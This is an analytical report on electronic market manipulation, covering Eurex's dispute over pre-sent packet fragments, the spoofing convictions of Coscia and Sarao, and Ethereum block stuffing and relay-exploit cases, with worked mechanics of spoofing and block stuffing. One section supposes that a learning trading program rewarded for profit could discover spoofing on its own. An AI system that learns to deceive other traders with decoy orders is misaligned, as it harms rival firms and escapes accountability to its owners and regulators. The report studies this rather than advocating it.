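Eurex says it permits what it calls advanced speculative triggering as long as traders follow its rules. It says it enforces those rules through continuous monitoring and random checks, and can ask a firm to make adjustments or suspend its connection. Its audits have found no abuse. It also says that the packets in question never reach the trading system because the switches discard them, that activity related to the practice accounts for "a minor share of overall traded volumes", and that it treats all participants equally.

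Jonas Ullmann, Eurex's chief operating officer, defended the system in Global Trading's *The need for speed*. He compared the discard address to a "trash bin" and said what goes into it affects no other participant. He called Mosaic's claim to have slipped corrupted data past the monitoring "incorrect", and said Eurex had repeatedly reviewed all of the firm's substantive concerns and found no merit in them.

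Vincent Akkermans, a senior developer at the trading firm Optiver until 2018, told Global Trading that he would be surprised if an exchange didn't notice large amounts of invalid traffic. He said his colleagues knew they could spoil a message at the last moment but also knew that the rules forbade it, and he believed they meant to send only valid messages. His account is useful evidence about one firm's culture, but he said he isn't a network engineer, and he left years before the period Mosaic complains about.

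Eurex also argued, as the Wiesbaden court recorded, that a limit on frames doesn't apply to the bytes before a frame because they aren't part of it. This is correct as a description of Ethernet, but it changes what "no abuse" means, because a monitoring system that counts frames will detect no violation however many fragments a firm sends, as long as none becomes a frame.

Mosaic replies that the numerical limit was not the only rule. In its network access guide, Eurex told participants to "use network protocols in an orderly fashion" and not to send corrupted frames, such as shortened ones. Mosaic obtained an expert opinion from the University of New Hampshire's InterOperability Laboratory, which tests network equipment, that the packets did not comply with the Ethernet standard. Mosaic also gave regulators a configuration for Eurex's existing monitoring equipment that it said would count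 the packets.

The laboratory's opinion covers the format but not the scope of Eurex's rules. Eurex's 2020 circular required all packets to be well formed, which seems to favour Mosaic. Eurex could answer that this requirement doesn't apply to a few bytes that never become a packet. A court might find that argument rather weak, because the stated purpose of the 2020 rules was to protect the system and keep competition fair, but no court has considered it so far.

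Mosaic also has a theory that Eurex would tolerate the practice because it earns money from the extra order-entry lines. Each line costs €72,000 a year, according to Celent, and the tactic is said to need three. But if ten firms each rented two extra lines, Eurex would earn only €1.44 million more a year, which seems a weak reason for a large exchange to risk its reputation. Eurex could just as well have believed that the traffic was harmless.

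### The court and the regulators

German states supervise their own exchanges, and Eurex's supervisor is a Hesse state authority. Mosaic asked the administrative court in Wiesbaden to order the supervisor to intervene. In December 2024 the court ruled that Mosaic had no standing to demand this, because under German law the supervisor acts "solely in the public interest" and not on behalf of a single firm. The court did not decide whether the fragments existed, broke the rules or cost anyone money.

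Mosaic complained to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, on 11 February 2025 and asked for "urgent intervention". It also complained to the French markets regulator. ESMA acknowledged the complaint but declined to comment on it to Global Trading, and Eurex said at the time that no authority had contacted it about the matter. According to Mondo Visione's *Mosaic Finance vs. Eurex* (2025), Mosaic also raised its concerns with Germany's federal regulator, BaFin.

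In January 2026, Global Trading reported that Mosaic had accused the Hesse supervisor of failing to supervise Eurex. The European Commission had been investigating Eurex's parent company since at least November 2025, but for suspected collusion with the exchange group Nasdaq.

### Counting packets instead of frames

On 8 December 2025 the exchange announced a change to its limits. Eurex (2025) told members they could send custom patterns in the physical coding sublayer "to reduce latency", provided the patterns did not affect its trading or recording equipment or break its rules. This sublayer is the part of the network hardware that turns bytes into coded blocks for the cable, and one type of block marks the start of a packet. Eurex said it had not yet set specific limits for these patterns.

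This supports an important part of Mosaic's account. Traders were free to send signals below the level of a frame to be faster, and the frame limit did not cover those signals. Eurex did not say how many firms did so, how often, or how much time they saved. It also did not accept that the signals were corrupt.

From 20 April 2026, Eurex counts every block that marks the start of a packet, whether or not a complete packet follows. The amended *GTC Connection Agreement* replaces the word "frames" with "packets" and keeps the limits at 30,000 per second and 600,000 per minute on each order-entry line. Eurex also forbids sending packets in any way intended to get round these limits.

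People in the market told Global Trading that this amounts to a ban on what Mosaic had described. A Eurex spokesman said it doesn't prohibit advanced speculative triggering and is part of Eurex's regular work to improve its monitoring.

The new count should make a continuous stream nearly useless. The limit per minute allows one start every 100 microseconds on average. To save 6.4 nanoseconds, a trader must have sent a start within the 6.4 nanoseconds before the news arrived, which at that rate happens about once in 16,000 times. For a firm sending ten million starts a second, it would happen about once in 16.

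It isn't quite a complete ban. A trader could use up a whole second's allowance in less than a millisecond. That might still be profitable for someone who could predict very precisely when a market data packet would arrive, although this is hard to do.

Comparing reaction times from before and after 20 April would show whether the change made a difference. If firms had been using pre-sent bytes, the negative values should mostly disappear and the fastest reactions should slow by about 3 to 6 nanoseconds. If Schlamp is right about cables and noise, little should change. Members can get the necessary timestamps from Deutsche Börse, which also published charts of reaction times for June 2024 and February 2025. Neither Eurex nor Mosaic appears to have published a comparison that covers the months since April. A comparison would have to allow for changes in Eurex's equipment, because hardware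 upgrades between June 2024 and February 2025 altered the shortest possible delay from which reaction times are measured.

### Stricter rules elsewhere

Other exchanges were stricter. In January 2026 Global Trading described the New York Stock Exchange's (NYSE) position as tougher than Eurex's. By 20 February it had reported that NYSE and HKEX, which runs Hong Kong's exchange, had both told their members that they ban corrupted speculative triggering. Cboe, a US exchange group, announced a similar ban, formally recorded in the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026), but the SEC suspended the ban in March.

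MIAX (2026), which runs several US options exchanges, set out a stricter rule in the same weeks. On 16 January it told members that they may not corrupt packets so that the packets fail the check at the end of a frame. The receiver uses this check to detect damaged data. A trader who has started sending an order speculatively can spoil it at the last moment so that the exchange discards it. MIAX also prohibits intentionally splitting a message into two or more packets. A trader could otherwise send the first part early to get a place in the queue, and the rest once it knew what it wanted.

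MIAX (2022) had already told members not to deliberately prevent a frame or packet from reaching its gateway. Eurex, by contrast, built and documented discard addresses so that traders could start an order and then drop it in an orderly way. Celent, citing the network provider Pico, says that in recent years many exchanges, including CME, have introduced rules against deliberately corrupted or partial messages.

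### Did it degrade rivals or only outrun them?

Mosaic's lost races don't show whether a rival slowed its orders or was only faster. A firm that sends its first byte 3.2 nanoseconds sooner is faster than its rivals, even if it broke a rule to gain that time. It also degraded them only if its traffic slowed their orders.

In speculative triggering before July 2020, traders sent packets only to reserve a place. Each packet took up the uplink and then added load to the trading system, where other people's orders had to wait behind it.

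The fragments are harder to judge because their effect depends on their length. A switch can't tell where to send a packet until it has read the address, which comes after the eight alerting bytes. If a fragment ends before the address, the switch can't forward it and should discard it at the sender's own port, without delaying anyone. But according to Mosaic, some of the fragments were headers. Because the switch starts forwarding a packet before it is complete, a fragment long enough to include an address might reach the shared uplink and block it for some nanoseconds. Eurex says that the switches discarded this traffic. If they did so at the sender's port, as they do with packets sent to the discard addresses, the tactic gave the sender a head start without delaying rivals.

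Slashdot's *High-Speed Traders Are Feuding* quotes the Wall Street Journal's description of traders bombarding Eurex with "useless data" to keep their connections warm. The word "bombard" suggests an attack on the exchange, while a warm connection only helps the firm that owns it. Mosaic told Celent that the practice amounted to hacking the Eurex network, but Mosaic's explanation of how it works is almost entirely about the user's order leaving sooner.

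Eurex is in a good position to find out, because Deutsche Börse records traffic at three points on the way into T7 and can see patterns at the physical level with its new monitoring. It could check whether any fragments appeared beyond the access switch, and compare how long other firms' orders took to cross that switch with and without a stream running. Streams might be heaviest at busy times, when everyone's orders are slower anyway, so a fairer test would have been to make firms stop streaming during randomly chosen hours. If other firms' orders crossed the switch just as quickly in both sets of hours, the streams did not degrade them.

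Even a pure head start can raise rivals' costs, because a rival that wants to keep up has to rent two more lines, at €144,000 a year, and build hardware to use them. But the first firm pays the same, so this is closer to the wasteful race for speed that Budish and colleagues describe than to the unequal increase in costs that Salop and Scheffman had in mind.

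## Spoofing and the Coscia conviction

Spoofing uses false orders to make a rival's program misestimate supply and demand. The program receives the orders on time and processes them correctly, whereas quote stuffing slows the rival down.

The evidence is also much better than for quote stuffing or the fragments at Eurex. In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted a futures trader, Michael Coscia, after hearing from the programmer who wrote his software and from several firms that lost money to it.

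### How false orders work

Unfilled orders in the order book help predict the price. If traders are offering ten times as many shares as others want to buy, the price will probably fall, so a program that owns shares has reason to sell at once. Jonathan Eddy of the trading firm D. E. Shaw testified that his firm's program used this imbalance in deciding whether to trade, as Judge Kenneth Ripple recounted in *United States of America v. Michael Coscia* (2021).

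The prediction works only if most orders are sincere, and an insincere order costs almost nothing if it doesn't trade. Suppose a share is worth $10.02. Buyers are bidding for 300 shares at $10.00 and 300 at $9.99, and sellers are offering 300 at $10.04 and 300 at $10.05. A spoofer wants to buy 100 shares cheaply.

| Event | Shares buyers want | Shares on offer | Sell side's share of the book |
|---|---|---|---|
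| Starting point | 600 | 600 | 50% |
| Spoofer bids for 100 shares at $10.01 | 700 | 600 | 46% |
| Spoofer offers 2,000 shares each at $10.05, $10.04 and $10.03 | 700 | 6,600 | 90% |
| Rival's program sells the spoofer 100 shares at $10.01 | 600 | 6,600 | 92% |
| Spoofer cancels all 6,000 shares of its offers | 600 | 600 | 50% |

The small bid is genuine and the three large offers are false. Before they appeared, the rival's program might have waited for a buyer at $10.04. With 90% of the book now on the sell side, it predicts that the price will fall and sells at $10.01.

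The spoofer then reverses the procedure. It offers its 100 shares at $10.03, places false bids below that price, and sells to a program that now predicts the price will rise. The spoofer makes 2 cents a share, or $2. The two programs it traded with each lose a cent a share, because the share was worth $10.02 throughout.

An honest market maker could place the same two small orders and earn the same $2. But without the false orders, it would have to wait longer for people who wanted to trade, and the price might move against it in the meantime.

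They also carry a risk, because someone who ignores the imbalance might buy the 2,000 shares at $10.03 before the spoofer can cancel. If the spoofer then had to buy them back at $10.08, it would lose $100, which is the profit from 50 successful cycles. Spoofing by computer therefore depends on cancelling very quickly.

### Coscia's two programs

Coscia had been a registered floor broker since 1988 and owned a small firm in New Jersey, Panther Energy Trading. He hired a programmer, Jeremiah Park, to write two programs called Flash Trader and Quote Trader. According to the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Sections 6(c) and 6(d)*, Coscia spoofed in 18 futures contracts, including crude oil, natural gas, corn and wheat, on CME's exchanges from 8 August to 18 October 2011. He also used the programs on ICE Futures Europe, an exchange in London.

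The *Final Notice* (2013) from Britain's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes one full cycle of trading by Coscia's program on the London market. When it began, buyers of Brent crude oil futures were bidding $115.86 a barrel and sellers were asking $115.88. The program bid for 17 contracts at $115.86. Over the next 231 milliseconds it offered 122 contracts at $115.89, then 85 at $115.88, then 54 at $115.87. One millisecond after the last offer, it bought three contracts at $115.86, and two milliseconds later it bought the other 14. Within another 31 milliseconds, it had cancelled all 261 contracts it had offered.

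The program then offered its 17 contracts at $115.88 and placed bids for 309 contracts. It sold the 17 and cancelled the bids. The whole cycle took 609 milliseconds and made $340, which is 2 cents a barrel on 17,000 barrels.

Coscia's program started only if the price had been steady for a minimum time, the gap between buying and selling prices was wide enough, and the best orders on each side were within set size limits. Under these conditions, its false orders were very conspicuous, typically making up 75% of all the orders near the best price on their side of the book. Coscia's average order in Brent was for 40 contracts, compared with a market average of two.

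The orders came and went too quickly for any human to react, and the FCA concluded that the traders most likely to be affected were those using automated systems. Quote stuffing should mainly hurt firms with slow equipment. Buying a faster computer doesn't protect a firm from this kind of spoofing, however, which works best on fast firms because a slow program may not react before the false orders are gone.

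The programs repeated the pattern tens of thousands of times and placed more than 450,000 large orders. They earned Coscia about $1.4 million in ten weeks, according to the first appeal opinion, Ripple's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017). Witnesses from rival firms described losses of $480 in 400 milliseconds, $10,000 in an hour and, in one case, probably "low hundreds of thousands of dollars". The judges accepted that nobody could reasonably calculate the total loss because Coscia had traded anonymously with so many others.

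The FCA found that Coscia's trading had no significant effect on the prices of the London contracts. He didn't need to move prices much, because each cycle only required someone to accept a price a cent or two worse than they could otherwise have got. But at least one large participant stopped trading on the exchange because of how his orders affected its algorithms, which left everyone else with fewer firms to trade with.

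### How prosecutors proved intent

The US law that made spoofing a crime in 2010 defines it by the intent to cancel an order before it trades. Prosecutors therefore had to show that Coscia intended to cancel his large orders when he placed them, not just that he cancelled them later.

Park gave the most direct evidence. He testified that Coscia had asked for a program that acted "like a decoy" and would be "used to pump" the market. Park understood this to mean that Coscia wanted other algorithms to react.

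The design of the programs supported him. They cancelled the large orders in any of these circumstances:

- A set time had passed, usually measured in milliseconds.
- Another trader had filled part of a large order.
- The small order had traded in full.

If only part of the small order traded, the large orders stayed in place. The programs therefore protected the large orders from trading and gave the small ones every chance to trade.

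The trading records showed that the design worked. On CME, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders traded, but only 0.08% of his large ones did. Hank Bessembinder, a financial markets expert, testified that Coscia cancelled over 97% of his large orders within a second, while other high-frequency traders cancelled just under 35% of theirs that fast. More than 60% of Coscia's orders were large, compared with about 0.25% of the other traders' orders.

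Over two months, Coscia accounted for 91% of the large Brent futures orders that a trader cancelled after a small order on the opposite side had traded. Ripple's 2017 opinion put the share at 96%, because the exchange had miscounted, and mistakenly described it as a share of all Brent cancellations. Ripple gave the correct percentage in 2021, when the court refused Coscia a new trial. By Coscia's own count, he made only 0.066% of all Brent cancellations. The 91% figure is still strong evidence because it measures the suspicious sequence itself, but it comes from the exchange's alert system and so depends on what that system was set to detect.

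Coscia testified that he hadn't cared which side traded. He said he had noticed that people traded more when the book was lopsided, so he built a program to make it lopsided and hoped to trade on either side. But he traded more than ten times as many contracts through his small orders as through his large ones, which is hard to reconcile with indifference. When CFTC lawyers had earlier asked why only the large orders had this protection, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed."

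The jury took about an hour to convict Coscia on all 12 counts, six of spoofing and six of commodities fraud. It was the first federal prosecution under the new law, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois, in *High-Frequency Trader Convicted of Disrupting Commodity Futures Market in First Federal Prosecution*. The judge sentenced him to three years in prison. Coscia had already settled with regulators in 2013. The CFTC made him give up $1.4 million in profits and pay a $1.4 million penalty, and banned him from trading for a year, while the FCA fined him about $900,000.

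### Honest traders cancel most of their orders too

On appeal, Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, and that nothing tangible separated his intentions from theirs. The 98% figure is plausible, since an honest market maker can easily cancel dozens of orders for each one that trades.

The court said that the law depends on a trader's intention when placing the order, not on how often the trader cancels. Judge Ripple compared Coscia's large orders with some legitimate types. A fill-or-kill order is cancelled unless it can trade in full at once, and an iceberg order hides most of its size. Both can mislead someone watching the order book, but traders who place them intend to trade under some conditions. The court found that Coscia had meant to cancel his large orders from the start.

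"Meant to" matters because the large orders did sometimes trade. Coscia's lawyer told the jury that they had traded, in full or in part, more than 8,000 times. That is less than 2% of the large orders, but these trades could be costly. A compliance director at the London exchange attributed one loss of $122,180 to a large order that traded, although Coscia later disputed the cause.

A trader's behavior after a trade is probably a better guide to intent than the cancellation rate. A seller who wants to sell 122 contracts and has sold five still has 117 to sell, but Coscia's program withdrew the rest. A market maker might do that too if it feared that the buyer knew something. But a market maker that has just bought 17 contracts has more reason to sell than before, and Coscia's program cancelled its sell orders at exactly that moment.

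Even a very large gap between the share of a trader's small orders that fill and the share of large orders that fill is weak evidence of spoofing by itself. After the trial, Coscia obtained CME data and counted 1,189 traders with a bigger gap than his. The court rejected the comparison because he had compared their results in single markets with his average across 17. That objection was fair, but a regulator who looked only for such gaps would still have many traders to investigate.

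### If the program had learned the pattern itself

Suppose a firm had instead given a learning program access to the order book and rewarded it for profit. The program might learn by trial and error that large orders on one side help small orders trade on the other. Researchers have tested this possibility in simulated markets. The program's trading records could look exactly like Coscia's.

Most of the other evidence would be missing. Nobody would have asked a programmer for a decoy. The cancellation rules would not appear as readable instructions, because training would have spread the behaviour across a large set of numbers. The owner could truthfully say that this was just how the program traded, an answer that sounded weak coming from Coscia.

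Even in Coscia's case, Park wrote the code but Coscia intended the spoofing. Prosecutors never charged Park, and argued in a later case that his testimony didn't show he knew Coscia meant to spoof. Ripple held that Park's state of mind had no bearing on Coscia's. When an algorithm learns its strategy, someone may have written the code without anyone intending to spoof.

Courts allow juries to infer intent from circumstances, so fill rates, cancellation times and rivals' testimony would still count. But a strategy's pattern, which is good evidence of purpose when a person designed it, is much weaker evidence of what the owner wanted when a program found it by itself. Investigators could run the program on artificial order books to see whether it reliably cancels the large orders once the small one trades. This would better establish what the program does, but it would not establish anyone's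 purpose.

The owner's reaction to a warning could reveal more. Coscia stopped using his programs when the London exchange told him of its concerns, and the FCA counted this in his favour. An owner who left a learning program running after a similar warning would find it much harder to plead ignorance.

### Navinder Sarao and the flash crash

Navinder Sarao, who traded S&P 500 futures, also used programs whose design showed their purpose. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) describes one that kept a block of large sell orders slightly above the best selling price. Whenever the price moved, the program moved the whole block within about half a second, so that other traders could see the orders but very rarely trade against them.

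Another program used price-time priority to keep Sarao's orders at the back of the queue. When someone joined the queue behind one of his orders, the program added one contract to it, and the exchange moved the enlarged order to the back. Fast firms spend heavily to get to the front of such queues, so it is hard to think of an honest reason for repeatedly giving up a place.

Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud and admitted gaining $12.9 million. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. He had already spent four months in jail and had helped the government identify other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

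Sarao's part in the flash crash of 6 May 2010 is much less certain. According to the court order in the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his orders made up 20% to 29% of the sell side that day and were worth $170 million to over $200 million. His program changed them more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book, which is a weaker claim than that he caused the crash.

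By early afternoon, sell orders were more than twice as large as buy orders, according to the complaint reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*. If Sarao's orders were 29% of the sell side at that point, sell orders would still have been at least 1.4 times as large as buy orders without them. He cancelled his orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about two minutes before the steepest part of the fall began.

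Aldrich and colleagues thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders had caused the crash. They found that imbalances far from the best price had little or no relationship with later price movements. They couldn't rule out that some programs read that part of the order book and drove other traders away.

This is consistent with the $9.7 million that Sarao admitted making from the block of sell orders, because he activated that program 3,653 times and it earned about $2,650 each time on average. The smallest possible price move in these futures is worth $12.50 per contract, so a single such move on about 210 contracts would have earned that much. In the crash, the price fell by roughly 200 times that minimum move in under four minutes.

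## Blockchain auctions won by blocking or baiting other bots

Traders on a public blockchain can often see each other's transactions before they take effect, and can pay to have their own go first. Some have won large sums by keeping rivals' bids out of the blockchain or by luring rivals' bots (automated trading programs) into terrible trades. Because the record is public, analysts can often reconstruct what happened transaction by transaction, but it is still difficult to work out why someone sent a transaction.

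### Block space and the public queue

All three cases below took place on Ethereum, a blockchain that adds transactions in batches called blocks, about one every 12 to 14 seconds. Every transaction uses gas, a unit of computing work, and each block has a gas limit. Ethereum's currency is ether (ETH), and senders offer a price per unit of gas in gwei, or billionths of an ether. A transaction that uses 200,000 gas at 50 gwei costs 0.01 ETH.

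Before a transaction gets into a block, it usually waits in a public queue called the mempool. Each computer in the network keeps its own copy of this queue. Miners chose which transactions went into a block until 2022, when validators took over. Both earn more by choosing the transactions that pay the most, so a higher bid normally goes ahead of a lower one that arrived earlier. Anyone willing to pay enough can buy nearly all the space in a block. Doing this to keep other people's transactions out is called block stuffing.

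Block stuffing is the blockchain counterpart of quote stuffing, but it costs more. US stock exchanges didn't charge for cancelled orders, but on Ethereum the stuffer pays for all the gas its transactions use, even if they fail.

### Fomo3D: three minutes without a rival

Fomo3D was a gambling game run by a program on Ethereum. Players bought "keys", and the money went into a pot. A timer started at 24 hours, and each key added 30 seconds. When the timer reached zero, the last person to buy a key won the biggest share of the pot. Keys became more expensive as the game went on, and players used bots to buy one whenever time was running out.

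On 22 August 2018, one player bought a key, kept everyone else from buying another for 175 seconds, and won 10,469 ETH. Vice valued the prize at just under $3 million and reported a total pot of 21,811 ETH.

*The Anatomy of a Block Stuffing Attack* (2018) reconstructs how the player did it. The winner had written a program that ran meaningless instructions until it had used up a chosen amount of gas. The gas limit was 8 million per block and buying a key took about 300,000 to 500,000, so the winner didn't have to fill a block completely. It was enough to leave too little room for a key. The winner sent a few very large transactions and some smaller ones to fill the gaps, all at 501 gwei. These are the last three blocks before the round ended:

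| Block | Winner's share of the gas limit | Winner's fees | Other transactions in the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6191906 | 100% | 4.01 ETH | None |
| 6191907 | 95% | 3.81 ETH | A rival's failed attempt to buy a key |
| 6191908 | 99.6% | 3.99 ETH | One unrelated transfer |

There were 12 blocks between the one with the winner's last key and the one that ended the round. Filling all of them at this price would have cost the winner about 48 ETH, less than half a per cent of the prize. By the condition for when degrading a rival pays, the attack was worth trying if it raised the player's chance of winning by more than about half a percentage point.

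The blocking nearly failed in block 6191907, when a rival offered a gas price of 5,560 gwei, 11 times the winner's, and the miner put that transaction first. But the rival had set a gas limit of 379,000, which was slightly too low, so the purchase failed and the rival lost 2.1 ETH in fees. The rival tried again and got first place in block 6191909, but the timer had already run out, so the transaction only triggered the payment to the winner.

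A stuffer has to pay to fill almost every block, while a defender needs room for only one purchase, so the defender can offer a much higher price per unit of gas and still spend less in total. The attack worked because the other bots didn't react in time or reacted incorrectly. It would be much riskier against bots whose programmers had prepared for it.

The evidence of intent is far stronger than in the quote stuffing studies, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason to write a program that wastes a chosen amount of gas. After the round ended, the winner's remaining transactions used only 37,633 gas each, apparently because the program checked the state of the game and stopped wasting gas. Ethereum users who had nothing to do with Fomo3D also had to wait unless they were willing to pay over 501 gwei.

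The game's developers didn't treat this as cheating. According to Vice, one of them announced that the winner had outskilled everyone else. Similar attacks decided the next two rounds, whose winners took 3,264 ETH and then 376 ETH. *The Anatomy of a Block Stuffing Attack* suggests that people lost interest once there was a known method for winning. The tactic was also becoming less profitable, since stuffing 12 blocks at the first round's prices would have cost about 13% of the third prize.

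### MakerDAO: collateral for nothing

MakerDAO is a lending system on Ethereum. In March 2020, its borrowers locked up ether as collateral and received DAI, a token meant to be worth one dollar. If the collateral's value fell below 150% of the debt, the system auctioned it in lots of up to 50 ETH. Bots called keepers were supposed to bid against each other. An auction ended after ten minutes without a higher bid, and the borrower got back whatever remained after the debt and a 13% penalty.

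On 12 March 2020, as markets panicked over the coronavirus, the price of ether fell by 43%, from $194 to $111. Over the next day or so, MakerDAO held 3,994 auctions, and bidders who offered nothing won 1,462 of them. Blocknative's *Evidence of Mempool Manipulation on Black Thursday* puts the borrowers' loss at $8.32 million, or about $5,700 per zero-bid auction, roughly the value of 50 ETH near the bottom of the crash. The auctions also raised too little to cover the loans. Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* estimates that at least $4.5 million worth of DAI had no collateral behind it afterwards.

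A keeper could have made thousands of dollars by bidding a small amount, and some tried. Blocknative describes an auction in which someone bid zero just before 16:00 UTC, with a gas price of 200 gwei. Eight minutes later, with almost two minutes left, a keeper made a higher bid with a gas price of 450 gwei, but the bid never got into a block. The keeper then offered a gas price of 4,500 gwei, which was too late and wouldn't have helped anyway.

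Higher fees didn't help because Ethereum numbers each account's transactions and executes them in order. Suppose a keeper has sent transactions 7, 8 and 9. If the mempool fills up, a computer that stores it drops the transactions with the lowest fees. If transaction 7 is among them, 8 and 9 have to wait, however much they pay. The keeper has to notice the gap and resend 7 with a higher fee, and many bots weren't programmed to do that.

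### Did anyone clog the queue on purpose?

Blocknative, which sells mempool monitoring, argues that the zero-bid auctions were "an engineered event". It had recorded over 30 million rows of data, including transactions that never reached a block and so do not appear on the blockchain.

Blocknative's records show a surge, starting at exactly 09:00 UTC on 12 March, of transactions that offered about 5 gwei when the market required 30 or more. A sender who wants to replace a waiting transaction normally has to raise the fee by at least 10%, a rule meant to prevent spam. But a computer that has dropped a transaction keeps no record of it, and will accept a slightly altered copy at the same low fee. Blocknative found bots that repeatedly sent such copies and named them hammerbots. One of them sent 418 versions of a single transaction in under an hour. More than 20 accounts showed the same behaviour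 within one minute.

Unlike the Fomo3D winner, someone flooding the mempool like this pays almost nothing, because a transaction that never gets into a block costs no fee. There was also a strong motive, with over $8 million at stake. An attacker can evict other people's transactions from the mempool cheaply, for instance with chains of transactions that look valid until the first one executes. ForkLog mentions a report of a test attack on 8 March, four days earlier, though analysts found no evidence that the attackers were involved in the fall in prices.

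Glassnode explains the winning zero bids without an attacker. As ether crashed, people rushed to move or sell it, and the average gas price for the day rose more than sixfold to almost 80 gwei. The services that report market prices to programs on Ethereum couldn't get their updates through. At one point MakerDAO was using a price of $166 when ether was worth about $130. When the update arrived, the reported price dropped by more than 20% at once, and a huge number of loans went to auction together. Transactions from keepers offering ordinary fees got stuck, somebody noticed that bids of zero were winning, and others did the same. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) similarly calls the episode a "near-perfect storm of externalities".

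Blocknative's evidence shows that bots made the congestion worse, but it is much weaker evidence of a plot. Blocknative concedes that the pattern may be related to backrunning, in which a bot tries to place its transaction immediately after someone else's. A backrunning bot has a reason to send many copies and to keep the fee low, since paying more could put it ahead of its target. Blocknative also says that the hammerbots never intended their transactions to go through, but in its main example, the last of the 418 versions paid a higher fee and went through, as one would expect if the sender wanted the trade.

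The analysis also doesn't connect any of the hammerbot accounts to the people who won auctions with zero bids, and the surge it documents in most detail began about seven hours before the auction it uses as an example. Without such a link, the most likely explanation is that the zero bidders took advantage of congestion they hadn't planned. In that case, they made very low bids while their rivals' bots weren't working, but did nothing to degrade those rivals. Finding that the same person had funded both sets of accounts would overturn that explanation.

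*Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system* (Kjaeer, 2021) found that the auctions worked well most of the time but not under that day's stress. MakerDAO responded by extending the ten-minute limit to six hours and raising the maximum lot to 500 ETH. These changes help against both congestion and attacks. At Fomo3D's prices, stuffing every block would cost about 180 ETH for ten minutes and about 6,400 ETH for six hours. The longer limit also gives the owner of a stuck keeper time to wake up and fix it.

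### The Peraire-Bueno brothers and the sandwich bots

In April 2023 two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, took about $25 million in 12 seconds from bots belonging to three traders. They baited the bots instead of blocking them, then used a flaw in other people's software to change the order of the trades.

The victims were sandwich bots. Suppose a large purchase waiting in the mempool will push a token's price from $1.00 to $1.10. A sandwich bot buys the token just before that purchase, lets the other person buy at a worse price, and sells immediately afterwards. The bot makes money as long as the other purchase happens between its two trades. If it doesn't, the bot may be left with tokens nobody wants.

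Sandwich bots therefore need to keep their plans secret from whoever decides the final order of transactions in a block. Most validators don't build their own blocks. Trading bots send bundles of transactions to specialised builders, who assemble entire blocks and bid for the validator to use theirs (Paradigm, 2025). Most validators receive these bids through a program called MEV-Boost. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from choosing the order of transactions.) An intermediary called a relay first shows the validator only a header, a summary that doesn't reveal the trades. The validator must commit to the block by signing the header before the relay hands over the contents.

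Flashbots' *Post mortem* (2023), by the organisation that maintains the relay software, explains how this failed:

1. The brothers set up validators of their own and waited until the network chose one to propose a block.
2. They put purchases of thinly traded tokens into the mempool, set to accept any price at all. There were eight of these baits, according to Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*.
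3. Several bots built sandwiches around the baits, a builder put them into a block, and the block went to a relay called Ultra Sound.
4. The brothers' validator signed a header in which two important fields were set to zero. The relay checked the signature but not the fields.
5. The relay tried to publish the block. Other computers on the network rejected it because the header was invalid, but the relay gave the validator the full contents anyway.
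6. The validator built a new block in which the bots bought the tokens as planned, but the brothers then sold their own tokens into the raised price instead of completing the bait purchases.

At the trial, prosecutors gave the example of a bot that paid $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25.

The zeros in the header caused the network to reject the relay's version of the block, so the brothers' block had no competitor. If the validator had signed a valid header and then published a different block, the relay's version would have competed with it and had a head start.

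The brothers attacked both their rivals' software and the shared infrastructure. The bait worked because the bots reliably reacted to a certain kind of order, much like the programs that lost money to Coscia. But if the relay had kept the block secret, the bait would have earned the brothers nothing and might have lost them a lot of money.

Flashbots and the relay operators fixed the flaw within hours by making relays withhold a block's contents unless they had published it successfully. Flashbots reported in its *Note on increased number of forked blocks/missed slots* (2023) that this extra step had slowed the relays and that the network was seeing more forked blocks, which happen when validators briefly disagree about which block comes next. The attack therefore indirectly harmed honest validators as well.

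### Was it fraud?

Federal prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with offenses including wire fraud and money laundering conspiracy. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*, they alleged that the brothers had studied the victims' trading habits for months, set up shell companies, and searched online for extradition procedures and ways to launder money.

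Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a lie that matters. Prosecutors said there were several, including baits that looked like purchases the brothers meant to complete and a header that appeared to commit them to a block they planned to replace. Prosecutors also argued that anyone who acts as a validator implicitly promises to behave like an honest one. DL News' *Court dispatch*, which covers a 2026 hearing, reports that the prosecutor Danielle Kudla said the case was about "deception, tricks, misrepresentations". The bots' owners had testified that they wouldn't have allowed the trades if they had known what would happen. Kudla also pointed out that, according to its specifications, MEV-Boost was designed to stop validators from changing blocks.

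The defence said that Ethereum and MEV-Boost had no terms of service to break, and that the baits contained no promise about transaction order. Judge Jessica Clarke asked whether the financial penalty Ethereum had imposed on the brothers' validator for its invalid signature worked like a rule. Their lawyer said it was only a "disincentive".

Prosecutors compared the baits to spoofing. In a brief supporting the brothers, the DeFi Education Fund (2025), which lobbies for blockchain-based finance, replied that traders on regulated exchanges accept binding rules against spoofing as a condition of trading there. Anyone with enough ether can become an Ethereum validator without agreeing to anything. The group argued that if the government wants validators to follow a code of conduct, it should pass one into law before prosecuting people for breaking it.

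This is a good argument against the "honest validator" theory, since nobody had written down what an honest validator must do. It is less convincing about the baits, because a person can deceive someone without having agreed to any terms of service. But the victims' bots were also trying to profit at the expense of what they took to be a careless buyer, and their owners knew what sort of market they were in.

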